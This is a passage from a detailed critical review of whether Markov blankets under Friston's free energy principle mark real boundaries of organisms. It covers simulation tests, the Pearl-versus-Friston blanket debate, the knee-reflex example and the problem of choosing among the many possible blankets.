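Friston replied that linear systems are a poor model of living ones. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested two nonlinear models, each with six variables. The first joins two copies of the chaotic Lorenz equations through one variable in each. Friston and his colleagues had previously found a blanket in this system, but only after replacing its long-run distribution with a Gaussian approximation. Aguilera and his co-authors instead estimated the distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and measured conditional mutual information. This is how much information the outside gives about the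 inside when the blanket's state is already known, and it is zero only if the blanket screens the inside from the outside exactly. It stayed above zero when the two copies were coupled and was close to zero when they were not.

The uncoupled comparison shows that the result is not just sampling error. However, the distribution was estimated by sorting each variable into 25 bins. The bins give only approximate values for the blanket variables, so some dependence between internal and external states could remain even if conditioning on the exact values would remove it.

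Their second model does not have this problem, because they could calculate its probabilities exactly. It is an Ising model, a network of units that are each either +1 or −1 and tend to follow the units connected to them. The blanket was exact when all the connections had the same strength, and were therefore symmetric, but not when their strengths were random and asymmetric. They compared 10,000 random networks at each setting and found that the dependence across the blanket grew with entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a film of the system from the same film played backwards. They acknowledge that six variables are few and that large systems may behave differently, but the result is awkward for a theory about living things, which produce entropy as long as they live. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*,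 conclude more generally that the loops and constant energy use of living systems make blankets "highly unusual".

### Tighter conditions and larger systems

Friston and his colleagues responded partly by stating their conditions more fully. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, rules out circulation between internal and external states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, rule it out between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They also limit the theory to blankets that arise from missing influences, which excludes systems tuned so that direct influences cancel. They admit that early formulations did not make this explicit.

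The one-way row of sugar, receptor and chemical fails the condition. Sugar tends to rise first and the chemical last, so a plot of one against the other turns mostly in one direction. This is circulation between outside and inside, even though neither drives the other directly. The new condition therefore excludes the counterexample. This is legitimate in a theorem, but anyone applying the theorem to a cell has to find out whether the cell meets the condition. Friston, Da Costa and Parr suggest that an even stricter condition, with no circulation between any of the four kinds of state, may commonly hold wherever influences have a short range.

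In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out exactly when missing influences lead to screening in systems with a Gaussian long-run distribution. They agree with Aguilera and his co-authors that missing influences don't guarantee screening in general. In the version with restricted circulation, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket exactly when certain sums of products are zero. Each product is the circulation between an external and a sensory state times the statistical dependence between that sensory state and an internal one.

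They then argue that these sums will usually be zero in large systems. If each variable is connected to only a few others, the two lists of numbers in each sum consist mostly of zeros. When both lists are very long, their few nonzero entries will probably be in different places, so every product is zero.

This argument has two difficulties. First, a blanket has to screen every pair of internal and external variables, and the number of pairs grows with the system. Suppose each variable's list has ten nonzero entries in random places. In a system of a thousand variables, about one pair of lists in ten overlaps. In a system of a million, only about one in ten thousand does, but there are a million times as many pairs, so a thousand times as many overlap. Second, in a system with short-range influences, the nonzero entries belong to neighbours rather than falling in random places. Variables on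 opposite sides of a thin membrane are close to the same parts of it, so their lists are the most likely to overlap, and the argument is weaker at the boundary than for variables far apart.

Heins and Da Costa also assume that statistical dependence is local, meaning that most pairs of variables are independent given all the others. This assumption is close to what they want to establish, and they say that whether it is fair depends on what one already believes about real systems.

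In reply to Aguilera and colleagues, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues argue in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that blankets are rare in small systems but "ubiquitous" in sufficiently large ones, and that essentially all physical systems have them. They rely on Dalton Sakthivadivel's *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems* (2022). As Ramstead describes it in *One person's modus ponens* (2022), this work replaces the strict blanket with a "soft" one that allows some dependence between inside and outside. A "blanket index", which is zero for a strict blanket, measures how far a system is from having one. Sakthivadivel proves that the index tends to zero as systems grow. Ramstead uses this result to answer Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems have no blanket.

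An index that tends to zero need not be close to zero in any particular cell. Applying the result to a bacterium would require knowing how quickly the index falls, whether the proof covers the bacterium's kind of couplings, and how much leakage is acceptable. The acceptable leakage matters because the theory's account of inference uses the blanket to determine what information the inside can carry about the outside. A leak of one part in a million would hardly affect that account, but the half that remained in the hand example would. A small index for a whole system also doesn't guarantee that a boundary chosen in advance, such as a membrane, is one of its blankets.

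### Screening by the past

In another reply, *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect the current sensory and active states to screen off the inside from the outside, and often reason to expect that they will not. Under mild assumptions, however, the history of those states does screen off the inside.

Memory illustrates the difference. Suppose someone reads a tide table at breakfast and spends the afternoon in a windowless office. At four o'clock they know whether the tide is in, although nothing they are seeing or doing then is related to the sea. Their present sensory and active states don't account for the match between what they know and where the water is, but a record of those states that includes breakfast does. Any organism that learns will create such dependencies, so a steady-state blanket is an especially poor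 fit for the systems the theory was meant to describe.

In the one-way row, conditioning on the receptor's present state leaves a covariance of about −0.042 between sugar and chemical. Adding a single reading from one unit of time earlier brings it to about −0.013, and a complete record brings it to zero. For a system with long memory, though, a short record may leave out the part that matters. A blanket made up of a whole life's sensations and movements is also much harder to measure than the state of a membrane.

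Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) shorten the record by treating two pasts as the same if they lead to the same predictions about the future, and they build blankets from the resulting groups. This keeps all of the past's predictive power in the most compact form. But the blanket is then a summary that somebody calculates from what happened at the organism's edge, rather than a set of things there.

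The path blanket requires that no blanket variable take input from both sides, a condition the row of metal blocks does not meet. Physical contact usually works in both directions, so a single layer between inside and outside will tend to break this rule. Two layers can satisfy it if the outside touches only the outer layer and the inside touches only the inner one, because each layer then takes input from only one side. If the influences between neighbours are also symmetric, the steady-state blanket holds too. A system can therefore have exact blankets of both kinds, but this arrangement needs the symmetry that Aguilera and his co-authors consider unrealistic for living things.

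### A test on chemical spots

Most of this debate concerns equations with a few variables or limits in which the number of variables goes to infinity. Few tests use anything that looks like an organism. Algorithms that search data for blankets cannot provide such tests if they assume that the underlying dynamics have blankets, as Beck and Ramstead's does. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) reports a direct test in a simulated chemical system. He knows of no earlier test of this kind on interacting structures that copy themselves.

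The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread and react on a flat surface. One of them, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other, the substrate, which is constantly replenished. At the settings Pearson used, the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide. The spots compete for substrate, and some disappear. All of this follows from two equations with only short-range interactions, so by Friston's reasoning the spots should be good candidates for having Markov blankets.

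Pearson used image-processing software to find the spots, which have a radius of about 21 pixels. He measured the inside as the average concentration of activator in a spot's core, and the outside as the average in a ring 24 pixels wide around the spot. The blanket was the flux, the net amounts of the two chemicals that diffuse across the spot's edge. He took these measurements in 2,500 separate runs and in 500 snapshots of one long run, which contained 96,315 observations of spots.

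Before conditioning, the correlation between inside and outside was about −0.24. Conditioning on the flux weakened it to between −0.18 and −0.19, removing 38 to 40% of the shared variance (the square of the correlation). Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence. He measured it in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

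| What one already knows | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flux across the edge | 0.130 |
| The concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux increased the mutual information between the inside and outside by 73%, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. For two Gaussian variables, those values correspond to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.48. The mutual information increased in all 20 of the random subsamples that Pearson drew.

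He attributes the rise in dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 to the flux being a collider. Chemicals diffuse according to the difference in concentration between the two sides of the edge, so both sides determine the flux. The concentrations at the edge itself are not a difference of this kind, and conditioning on them did reduce the dependence, though only by about a fifth, to 0.061. This contrast supports his explanation, and it means the rise is mostly evidence against using flux as a blanket. The small reduction at the edge is better evidence against thin blankets in general.

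Pearson tested explanations other than a failure of screening, including crowding, the stage of a spot's life, and changes that affect the whole surface at once, and none could explain the results. The correlation between inside and outside was about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third, so it builds up over a spot's life. The size of the linear effect is less certain. With a different method of finding spots, the remaining correlation fell to −0.068 in one version of the analysis, and adding the spot's size and shape to the flux reversed its sign. Pearson attributes the reversal to the close relation between size and flux, which makes the two together almost a measurement of the inside. The nonlinear result held up better under the second method, where knowing the flux raised the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

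He then added a band of the field outside the spot's edge to the blanket, to see how much of the surroundings it had to include before the screening worked. He measured the dependence between the spot's core and whatever lay beyond the band. With no band, it was 0.173 nats, a little higher than before because he defined the outside differently. A band of 8 pixels reduced it to 0.092, and one of 16 pixels to 0.032. With bands of 24 pixels or more, slightly more than a spot's radius, it never exceeded 0.005.

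This is the kind of blanket that supporters of the theory expect from short-range interactions. But Pearson repeated the measurement on disks of the same size where there was no spot, and a band only 16 pixels thick screened these too. Screening by a thick band is a property of the chemical field, whether or not a spot is present. The spots differ from empty patches in that their influence reaches slightly further.

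Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot, using the flux as the spot's sensory data. The free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as it might if the spot were modelling its surroundings. A simple measure of how far the spot's shape was from the average rose and fell in almost the same way. Since the flux does not screen off the spot's interior from its surroundings, the rise and fall in free energy is not evidence of a Markov blanket, and Pearson does not treat it as evidence of inference.

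Pearson's study is a limited basis for generalising, because it is a single-author preprint about one model at one setting. He reduced the inside and outside to one average each. This does not weaken the finding of dependence, because averaging can hide a dependence between two things but cannot create one. He also reduced the blanket to two averages, which could matter because the concentrations all the way round the edge might screen the inside from the outside better than their averages do.

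He also tested the spots at single instants, so his results bear on steady-state blankets, not path blankets. His equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes it. Without noise, the starting state determines everything that follows. The definition of a path blanket takes the starting state as known, so any set of variables in this model would satisfy it trivially. A useful test of path blankets would need a noisy version of the model.

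Even if the thick band counts as a blanket, it makes an odd boundary. A spot and its band together cover about 6,400 pixels, four to five times the area of the spot alone. The long run had about 193 spots at a time, which left roughly 5,400 pixels of surface for each. The bands of neighbouring spots must therefore overlap, although the spots themselves are separate.

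## Does the blanket belong to the system or to the model of it?

Pearson's result for his chemical spots depended on whether he took the blanket to be the flux across a spot's edge or the concentrations there. Because anyone who runs such a test has to choose what to measure, a blanket could be part of the system, as a membrane is, or part of somebody's description of it. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle have moved from one meaning to the other without justifying the step. Their paper drew 35 commentaries in the same journal, where they also published a reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*.

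### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues think that Markov blankets began as features of statistical models and that people now treat them as parts of the world. They call a blanket a "Pearl blanket" when it is a feature of a model, and a "Friston blanket" when people take it to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They don't rule out Friston blankets, but they argue that decades of successful use in statistics support only Pearl blankets, and that believing in Friston blankets requires further premises. They call moving from one to the other without those premises reification, which means mistaking a feature of a description for a part of the thing described, as if someone expected to find a map's contour lines on the hill itself.

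Much of the critics' evidence is about wording. In *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, Micah Allen and Friston first write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which commits them to very little. On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Other papers state that a blanket "induces" independence between inside and outside. But a set of variables counts as a blanket because the independence holds, so it cannot cause that independence, any more than having a majority causes a party to win over half the seats. Allen has since sided with the critics. In *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism* (Allen, 2022), he complains that researchers borrow formal concepts without engaging with them, and he counts some of his own papers as examples.

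Andrews (2022), in *Making reification concrete*, defends the literature by defining reification more narrowly. Children who pretend that sand is lava are not mistaken about sand. Similarly, scientists who talk as if an organism were a network are guilty of reification only if this leads them to wrong beliefs about what causes what. Andrews reads most of the work on blankets as exploration of this kind, which makes no claim to truth. This reading fits some papers, but not the boldest ones. Bruineberg and colleagues quote *Multiscale integration*, in which Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors call their claims about boundaries "ontological" and say they let biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". In his own commentary, Friston also confirms that he uses blankets to model the actual boundaries of living systems.

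Bruineberg and his co-authors connect the two kinds of blanket with two research programmes. In one, "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to infer what its limited data leave out, much as a scientist does. Neuroscientists then try to discover which model it is using. In one study that Bruineberg and his co-authors describe, researchers combined recordings of brain activity and eye movements to compare several models that people's brains might use to direct their gaze. A blanket in such a model identifies the variables relevant to a particular inference and does not mark where the person ends.

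In "inference within a model", researchers put the organism and its surroundings into a single model and look for the organism inside it, as Friston did with his simulated soup. The blanket now has to mark the organism's edge, so the model must match the world in the right way. Successful predictions about eye movements do not show that it does. Bruineberg and colleagues say people confuse the two programmes partly because active inference treats the organism itself as a model of its surroundings. The organism is then both the model and its user, whereas a scientist's model needs a separate user.

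### The doctor's hammer

In the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. Bruineberg and colleagues draw the causes of the leg's movement as a Bayesian network with seven variables. The doctor's intention leads to a hammer blow, and the patient's intention to kick leads to a motor command from the brain. The blow and the command both drive the spinal neurons, which move the leg. Somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it.

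If the motor command is the internal state, its blanket consists of its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the firing of the spinal neurons) and its co-parent (the hammer blow). The doctor's hammer is therefore part of the patient's boundary. Under the rule Friston used in 2013, it is a sensory state because something external drives it.

The hammer cannot be left out, because the neurons alone do not screen the patient's command from the hammer. Suppose the doctor strikes half the time and a blow sets off the neurons in 80% of cases. The patient independently sends a command one time in ten, and this always sets them off. If the neurons fire, there is a 22% chance that the patient sent a command. That chance falls to 12% if we learn that the hammer struck and rises to 100% if we learn that it did not.

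Treating the spinal neurons as the inside doesn't help, because their blanket consists of the hammer, the motor command, the leg's movement and the other person's kick. The kick then counts as an active state, although the patient had no part in it. Bruineberg and his co-authors conclude that one must either accept strange boundaries or drop co-parents from the blanket, which gives up conditional independence as the criterion for boundaries.

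In *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality* (2022), Hesp suggests a solution for some systems. He draws a separate copy of each variable for each moment, and assumes that influences are local and that the inside changes faster than its neighbours. Every co-parent is then also a parent, so no variable is in the blanket merely because it shares an effect with the inside. The knee reflex is not such a system, because a tap can set off the spinal neurons without first affecting the motor command.

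A strange boundary is not by itself a decisive objection to a model. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, points out that a realist can insist on judging a model by its accuracy, whether or not its boundary is intuitive. If an accurate model puts the hammer inside the patient's boundary, perhaps our intuitions about patients are wrong.

This defence works less well if two accurate models give different blankets. The hammer stretches the tendon, and the stretch leads to a nerve signal that sets off the neurons. If we add the tendon to the network, between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon becomes the co-parent. The command's blanket now consists of the patient's intention, the neurons and the tendon. The hammer is no longer part of it, although nothing in the doctor's surgery has changed.

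We can see why from the same numbers if we suppose that a blow sets off the neurons in 80% of cases because that is how often it stretches the tendon far enough.

| What one knows, besides that the neurons fired | Chance that the patient sent a command |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 22% |
| The hammer struck | 12% |
| The hammer struck and the tendon stretched | 10% |
| The hammer struck but the tendon did not stretch | 100% |
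| The hammer did not strike, so the tendon did not stretch | 100% |

If someone knows only about the hammer, learning about the tendon changes the probability from 12% to either 10% or 100%. Once they know about the tendon, learning about the hammer doesn't change the probability any further. The hammer is therefore an adequate screen only in a model that leaves out the tendon.

The chain continues past the tendon to a stretch sensor in the muscle, then a sensory nerve, then the chemicals that the nerve releases. Each one replaces the last in the blanket when somebody adds it to the model. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who objected that if a mind had access only to the cause nearest the brain, it would be restricted to "the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate", because there is always a cause still closer to the brain than the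 world next to the retina or fingertip.

As the model becomes more detailed, the blanket closes in on whatever the modeller put inside, rather than settling on the patient's skin. Suppose the inside consists of the patient's intention, the command and the spinal neurons. In the most detailed network, the chemicals at the synapse screen these from the hammer, so the patient's own tendon, muscle and sensory nerve are left outside. Moving them inside would push the boundary out to the surface of the knee, but only someone who already knew that they belonged to the patient would do that. Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, makes the general point that the method is circular, because one has to identify a system before one can look for its blanket.

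### Variables, thresholds and interests

Critics often say that blankets are "model-relative". This can mean that a blanket depends on which variables the model includes, on how strong an influence must be to count, or on what the investigator wants to know. These meanings have different consequences for whether a blanket can be an objective boundary.

The hammer and the tendon show how a blanket depends on the choice of variables. In the original network, the patient's intention, the neurons and the hammer screen off the command from the doctor's intention, the movement and the kick. This remains true after somebody adds the tendon, but the blanket then has to screen off a different list of variables. Once the variables are chosen, whether they are independent is not a matter of opinion. But a description of where a patient ends should not need the qualification "relative to these seven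 variables". Removing that qualification would require showing that one set of variables is the right one.

The usual way to choose between models makes this harder. Bruineberg and colleagues explain that Bayesian model selection selects the simplest model that accounts for the data, rather than a complete one. The alarm network, for example, leaves out the state of the neighbours' phone batteries, although a flat battery would stop them from calling. The data also limit the choice. Data from a brain scanner that averages over small blocks of tissue containing many neurons cannot support a model with a boundary between two neighbouring neurons.

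A boundary could therefore move when a study gets bigger. The best model might leave out the tendon with data from twenty patients but include it with data from twenty thousand. Estimates of a planet's mass also change as data accumulate, but they are all estimates of a single quantity that doesn't depend on the data. A model that leaves out known causes for simplicity is not an estimate of the patient's true edge, so there is no reason to expect its blanket to approach that edge.

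Exact independence is rare, so researchers have to set a threshold below which they ignore an influence. The critics' main example is Friston's soup, where they object that he counted only electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the physical forces, and that a different threshold would have given a very different network. They also note that, with suitable thresholds, one can find blankets around arbitrary fifths of a cell.

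The choice of tolerance is a convention, but this need not make a boundary subjective. Air thins gradually with height, so people who need an edge for the atmosphere agree on one, often 100 kilometres, but their choice doesn't affect the density of the air there. Likewise, how much dependence remains across a given surface is a fact, whatever tolerance one adopts. The convention becomes a problem when the boundary shifts a lot with the tolerance. If dependence across a cell dropped sharply at the membrane, nearly any tolerance would pick out the membrane. In Pearson's chemical spots, dependence fell gradually, so a stricter tolerance would require a thicker band. Researchers could measure whether the drop is sharper in living cells.

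Dependence on interests is the most serious of the three for anyone who wants an objective boundary, but Hipólito and van Es (2022) welcome it in *Free-energy pragmatics*. Their example is a baseball outfielder, who catches balls hit deep into the field. To understand how he catches a ball, researchers study the player, the ball and the ground he runs on. To understand how he plays baseball, they also need to include the other players and the score, and to understand his weekly leisure, they need to include much more. Hipólito and van Es conclude that the boundary of the system depends on the research question, and that researchers should stop looking for a boundary independent of it.

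Kiefer and Hohwy (2022), in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, give the best reply to this kind of argument. Interests determine which dependencies a scientist looks at, but a system can have many sets of dependencies, and all of them can be real. A doctor and an accountant notice different facts about the same person, and neither is making them up. This answers the charge that the dependencies are subjective, but it helps less with boundaries, because the outfielder ought to end in the same place in all three studies. Only the topic grows in that example, and a method that cannot distinguish the extent of a topic from the extent of a person cannot serve as a criterion for where the person ends.

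*Redressing the emperor in causal clothing* (Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado, 2022) places the boundary in the agent's own model of itself. To learn what its actions do, an agent has to separate the events it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Btesh and his co-authors cite experiments in which rats distinguished between a light or noise that signalled food and one they had produced themselves by pressing a button. The rats could do this only if they treated themselves as separate from the light and the food. Similarly, when a doctor strikes a patient, the blow is an action from the doctor's side and an event in the world from the patient's. This boundary doesn't depend on the scientist's interests, because the rat itself treats some events as its own doing. But only something that models itself can have such a boundary, which probably rules out most of the cells and organs to which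 people have applied Markov blankets.

### One kind of blanket or two?

Friston rejects the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets. In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), he argues that both are ordinary Markov blankets and that Friston blankets are just the version for systems that change over time. His example is the present, which screens the past from the future.

There is a good argument that the blanket belongs to the system. Conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, and Bruineberg and colleagues themselves note that one can read it directly from the distribution, without drawing a network. The temperature of a gas is also statistical, since it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, yet it belongs to the gas and not to the physicist. If an organism has a probability distribution of its own, its blankets should belong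 to it in the same way.

This shows that we can't deny a blanket is real just because it is statistical, but it doesn't show that organisms have the required distribution. A sealed container of gas settles down, so its long-run frequencies can be measured. A cell grows, divides or dies, and never settles into one lasting pattern. The steady-state distribution that a biologist assigns to it is an idealisation, which again raises the question of how well it fits. The two kinds of blanket also differ more than Friston allows. They share a definition, but the method that always finds a blanket in a Bayesian network can fail in the steady state of a changing system.

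Friston also accepts that no blanket is privileged, but denies that blankets are therefore arbitrary, because nature can have many real divisions. This is reasonable, but a blanket can mark a real division without marking where an agent ends.

*Markov blankets and Bayesian territories* (Beck, 2022) argues that the warning against confusing map and territory is true but has no practical use, because all anyone has is models, and observations are the nearest thing to a territory. On Beck's account, Pearl blankets apply to the hidden variables of a model, and Friston blankets can apply to the observations themselves. If the observations contain a blanket, someone who keeps observing it can predict what happens outside while ignoring what is inside. This is why most of physics can disregard what goes on inside a proton.

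Beck's proposal gives blankets a role that experiments can test, but observations depend on instruments. Someone who recorded only hammer blows would find the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and someone with a strain gauge on the tendon would find the tendon there. Both would predict correctly from what they had recorded. When researchers apply blankets to data instead of hidden variables, they still have to choose the variables, but they do so when deciding what to measure rather than during the analysis.

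### Real without being literal

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three views of blankets as boundaries. A literalist thinks the world is a network, so blankets are among its parts. A realist thinks blankets in a model represent real boundaries, though the world is not itself a network. An instrumentalist thinks only that it can be useful to model the world as a network.

They call literalism a "blanket-oriented ontology". They say it may appeal to some people, but the theory would have to assume it and could not establish it. They don't accuse anyone of believing that the world consists of nodes and arrows. Their main target is realism. Matching a model to an organism in some way is easy, but a realist needs a principled reason why one match is better than the alternatives. They doubt that the blanket adds much once somebody has justified using one model over another.

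Kiefer and Hohwy defend realism by explaining how models represent things. A theory's equations relate its variables to one another, and the theory succeeds if the same relations hold between parts of the world. Abstract variables can represent an organism made of cells, just as ink on a map can represent rivers. Kiefer and Hohwy reject the comparison with contour lines for the same reason. Contour lines represent the height of the ground, which is as real as a river, and a walker who crosses them on the map expecting to go uphill does go uphill.

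They are right about contour lines, so being abstract does not stop blankets from being real. But a realist gains little from this. Every point on the 300-metre contour really is 300 metres high, but the mountain does not begin there. A blanket could likewise be a real feature of an organism without being its edge. Kiefer and Hohwy seem content with that. They say that the free energy principle is interesting as an account of how systems maintain boundaries that we have already found, not as a way to tell organisms from their environments, "which we can do well enough without it". This may be a good reason to study blankets, but it means giving them up as a criterion for where an agent ends.

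Bruineberg and his co-authors call instrumentalism less problematic but less interesting. Two commentators disagree. Colombo argues that an instrument has to be useful, and that it is unclear whether active inference has produced new predictions or guided successful interventions. Facchin thinks instrumentalism about boundaries would be very interesting if it worked. It would require a reliable rule for identifying which models capture a system's structure, and another for identifying which independences in those models correspond to real boundaries. Anyone who had both rules could settle old disputes by calculation. Facchin thinks the attempt fails because of the circularity described above.

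### What the added assumptions contribute

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that people have confused instrumental and realist uses of blankets, but deny a sharp line between the two. A researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add features that represent the causes at work. These might include how a cell makes and repairs its own boundary, or how a mind depends on a body and its surroundings. Each addition commits the researcher to a more specific claim about the system and makes the model a better candidate for a realist reading.

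Early geneticists, for example, used "factors" to keep track of inherited traits without knowing what factors were. Geneticists later tied them to places on chromosomes and then to stretches of DNA. They did not have to decide in advance whether factors were tools or things. On this view, a blanket's dependence on further assumptions does not support instrumentalism, because every measurement depends on assumptions. Astronomers must assume a law of gravity to calculate a planet's mass, but the planet has a mass whatever they assume.

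Bruineberg and his co-authors suspect that everything interesting in the explanation comes from the additions. Seth and his colleagues reply that the additions are part of the explanation, and that the blanket still contributes by specifying the parts of the model that concern boundaries. This defends the combined model well, but it defends the blanket only if the model would explain less without it. If a model of how a cell repairs its membrane already shows where the cell ends, adding a blanket doesn't locate anything new. In a related case, Seth and his colleagues think it reasonable to say that a system has a model of its surroundings if saying so leads to testable predictions that nobody would otherwise have made. Blankets could meet the same standard by predicting a boundary that biologists had missed, but Seth and his colleagues don't give an example.

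An older dispute suggests what the assumptions would have to be. In *Return of the math* (2022), Colling describes a model of rhythmic movement based on experiments in which people rotated both wrists in opposite phase. As they sped up, their wrists switched to moving in phase. Two people who sit side by side and swing their legs in opposite phase show the same switch, and the same equations describe them. Because the equations do not split into one part for each person, some researchers took the pair to be a single system whose boundary encloses both people.

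Pendulum clocks can also synchronise. Colling points out that clocks side by side on one wall may do so while clocks on opposite walls do not, and that the equations cannot predict which will. The clocks synchronise because vibrations travel between them through the wall. Knowing this mechanism lets us work out when the equations apply, and he argues that anyone who uses blankets to draw boundaries needs independent facts of the same kind.

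Such facts would make the choice of variables far from arbitrary. In the knee-jerk example, we could put the tendon inside the patient and leave the hammer out because the tendon grew with the patient, gets its blood from the patient's heart and heals if it tears. A biologist who knows these things can draw that boundary without calculating any conditional independence.

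## Can one Markov blanket be singled out among the many?

Every group of variables in a network has a Markov blanket, and nothing in the definition favours the group that makes up a person. Even if biologists agreed on one list of variables for the doctor and the patient, so that nobody could move a boundary by adding a tendon to the model, they would still have to say which of those variables are the patient.

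### Counting blankets

A network of 20 variables has 2²⁰ possible groups, because each variable is either inside the group or not. Excluding the empty group and the whole set leaves 1,048,574, and Pearl's rule of taking parents, children and co-parents gives a blanket for every one. In many cases the group and its blanket together include all 20 variables, which leaves no outside to screen off.

How often this happens depends on the network. If the variables form a row in which each influences only the next, a group's blanket is its immediate neighbours. In that case, 157,304 of the groups have no outside, and the other 891,270 have an inside, a blanket and an outside. If every variable instead influences all the later ones, each is a parent or child of every other, and no group has an outside. Supporters of the free energy principle rely on sparse networks to get blankets at all, but these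 networks also have the most blankets to choose from.

An obvious remedy is to consider only connected groups. In the row, that reduces the 891,270 candidates to 206. It helps less in two dimensions, because ten squares on a grid can form 36,446 different connected shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately but not counting the different positions of each shape.

Including time adds many more blankets. Beck and Ramstead treat each place at each moment as a separate variable. One of their simulations follows 200 places along a burning fuse at 800 moments, which makes 160,000 variables, and the number of ways to choose which ones are inside the blanket has more than 48,000 digits. They conclude that the definition of a blanket is "too expansive to be of practical use" for deciding what counts as an object.

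If nearly every large system has Markov blankets, as *On Bayesian Mechanics* claims, it is harder to single one out, and having one hardly distinguishes an organism from the water around it. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks minds have several boundaries rather than one, but that is still far fewer than 891,270 blankets.

### The blanket of a chosen inside

Singling out one blanket is much easier once someone has chosen the internal states, because a given set of internal states often has only one smallest blanket. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) turns this into a rule for sorting all the states of a system. It starts from a set of internal states and treats two states as neighbours if they remain dependent when all the others are known. Neighbours of the internal states are active states. Any remaining neighbours of the internal and active states are sensory states, and everything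 else is external.

In a row of six states, choosing the first as internal makes the second active, the third sensory and the other three external. Choosing the second makes the first and third active and the fourth sensory. The choice of internal state determines all the other labels, but the rule provides no basis for choosing the first state over the second. It also labels a state active just because it is next to the internal state, whether or not it affects the external states.

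In statistics, the variable of interest is usually chosen first, as when a doctor wants to predict a particular disease from test results and needs only that disease's Markov boundary. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) describes a method for finding such boundaries, based on how much uncertainty about the chosen variable remains once a candidate set of other variables is known. Someone searching for agents has no chosen variable. Every variable or group of variables has its own Markov boundary, so even a perfect method for finding boundaries would not show which ones belong to agents.

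### Dense coupling, fixed membership and low entropy

Friston defined the inside of his simulated soup as the eight particles that scored highest for dense connection. This is sensible, since the parts of an organism usually interact more with one another than with their surroundings. But the scores pick out only one cluster.

Suppose a soup contains two separate clusters, one of five particles and one of four, and each particle interacts with all the others in its cluster. The five particles in the larger cluster get equal scores, and every other particle gets zero. The top eight would then be those five plus three picked arbitrarily from the particles that scored zero.

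In *Parcels and particles*, Friston and colleagues (2021) divide a set of states into many "particles", each with its own blanket, and use the division to mark out regions of the brain. This allows more than one thing per system. But identifying an animal's boundary still requires a reason to prefer a larger group of states to the brain regions within it.

A second rule requires the inside and the blanket to keep the same members over time. Beck and Ramstead explain that writers on the free energy principle adopted it to exclude things like an arbitrary small volume of water in a river. Water flows through such a volume, so each molecule enters and then leaves.

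The rule also excludes things we would want it to include. A flame travelling along a fuse burns different powder at each moment, so no fixed list of places stays inside it. A living animal constantly takes in and loses matter, so it satisfies the rule less well than its frozen corpse would.

Yet the same rule admits any segment of the fuse. Take the segment between the tenth and the twentieth centimetre. It always consists of the same places, and heat travelling along the fuse can reach them only through the places at either end. A few places at each end therefore form a blanket, whether the segment is unburnt, alight or ash. A fuse of 200 places has more than 20,000 such segments, and the rule admits them all while excluding the flame, the only thing on the fuse that most people would call an object.

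Another proposal uses entropy, a measure of how widely a set of states spreads over its possible values. Pearson reports that Friston's 2013 paper identifies the blankets with the lowest entropy and slowly changing members as biologically special. This fits Friston's theory, in which a living system's actions appear to limit the spread of its own states. But a stone's states spread even less than a bacterium's, so low entropy alone would select the stone over the bacterium.

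Comparing blankets of different sizes causes a further problem. If the variables are discrete, like the states of switches, adding one to a set never lowers the set's entropy, so the rule favours small blankets whatever they enclose. If the variables are continuous, like positions, the entropy depends on the units. Changing from metres to millimetres adds ln 1000, about 6.9, to the entropy for each variable. The entropy of a three-position blanket therefore rises by about 6.9 more than that of a two-position blanket, which can reverse their ranking.

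Pearson measured the other half of the proposal, slow change, in his chemical spots. In the time the chemical background takes to recover from a disturbance, a typical spot moves only about 3% of its radius. With that recovery time as the unit, the flux across the edge took about 60 units to lose most of its resemblance to its earlier values, compared with 48 for the inside and 62 for the outside. The boundary therefore changes more slowly than the inside, but not more slowly than the outside. By the simpler measure of movement, the spots do have slowly changing boundaries, but these still failed to screen off the inside from the outside. A selection rule can therefore rank the candidates without the top-ranked one being a Markov blanket.

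### Agents that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) gives a more general argument against fixed membership, one that doesn't depend on flames or metabolism and that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A blanket in a causal graph is a set of nodes, and in a physical model each node stands for what is happening at some place and time. The choice of nodes cannot depend on what happens there, but agents move in response to their surroundings.

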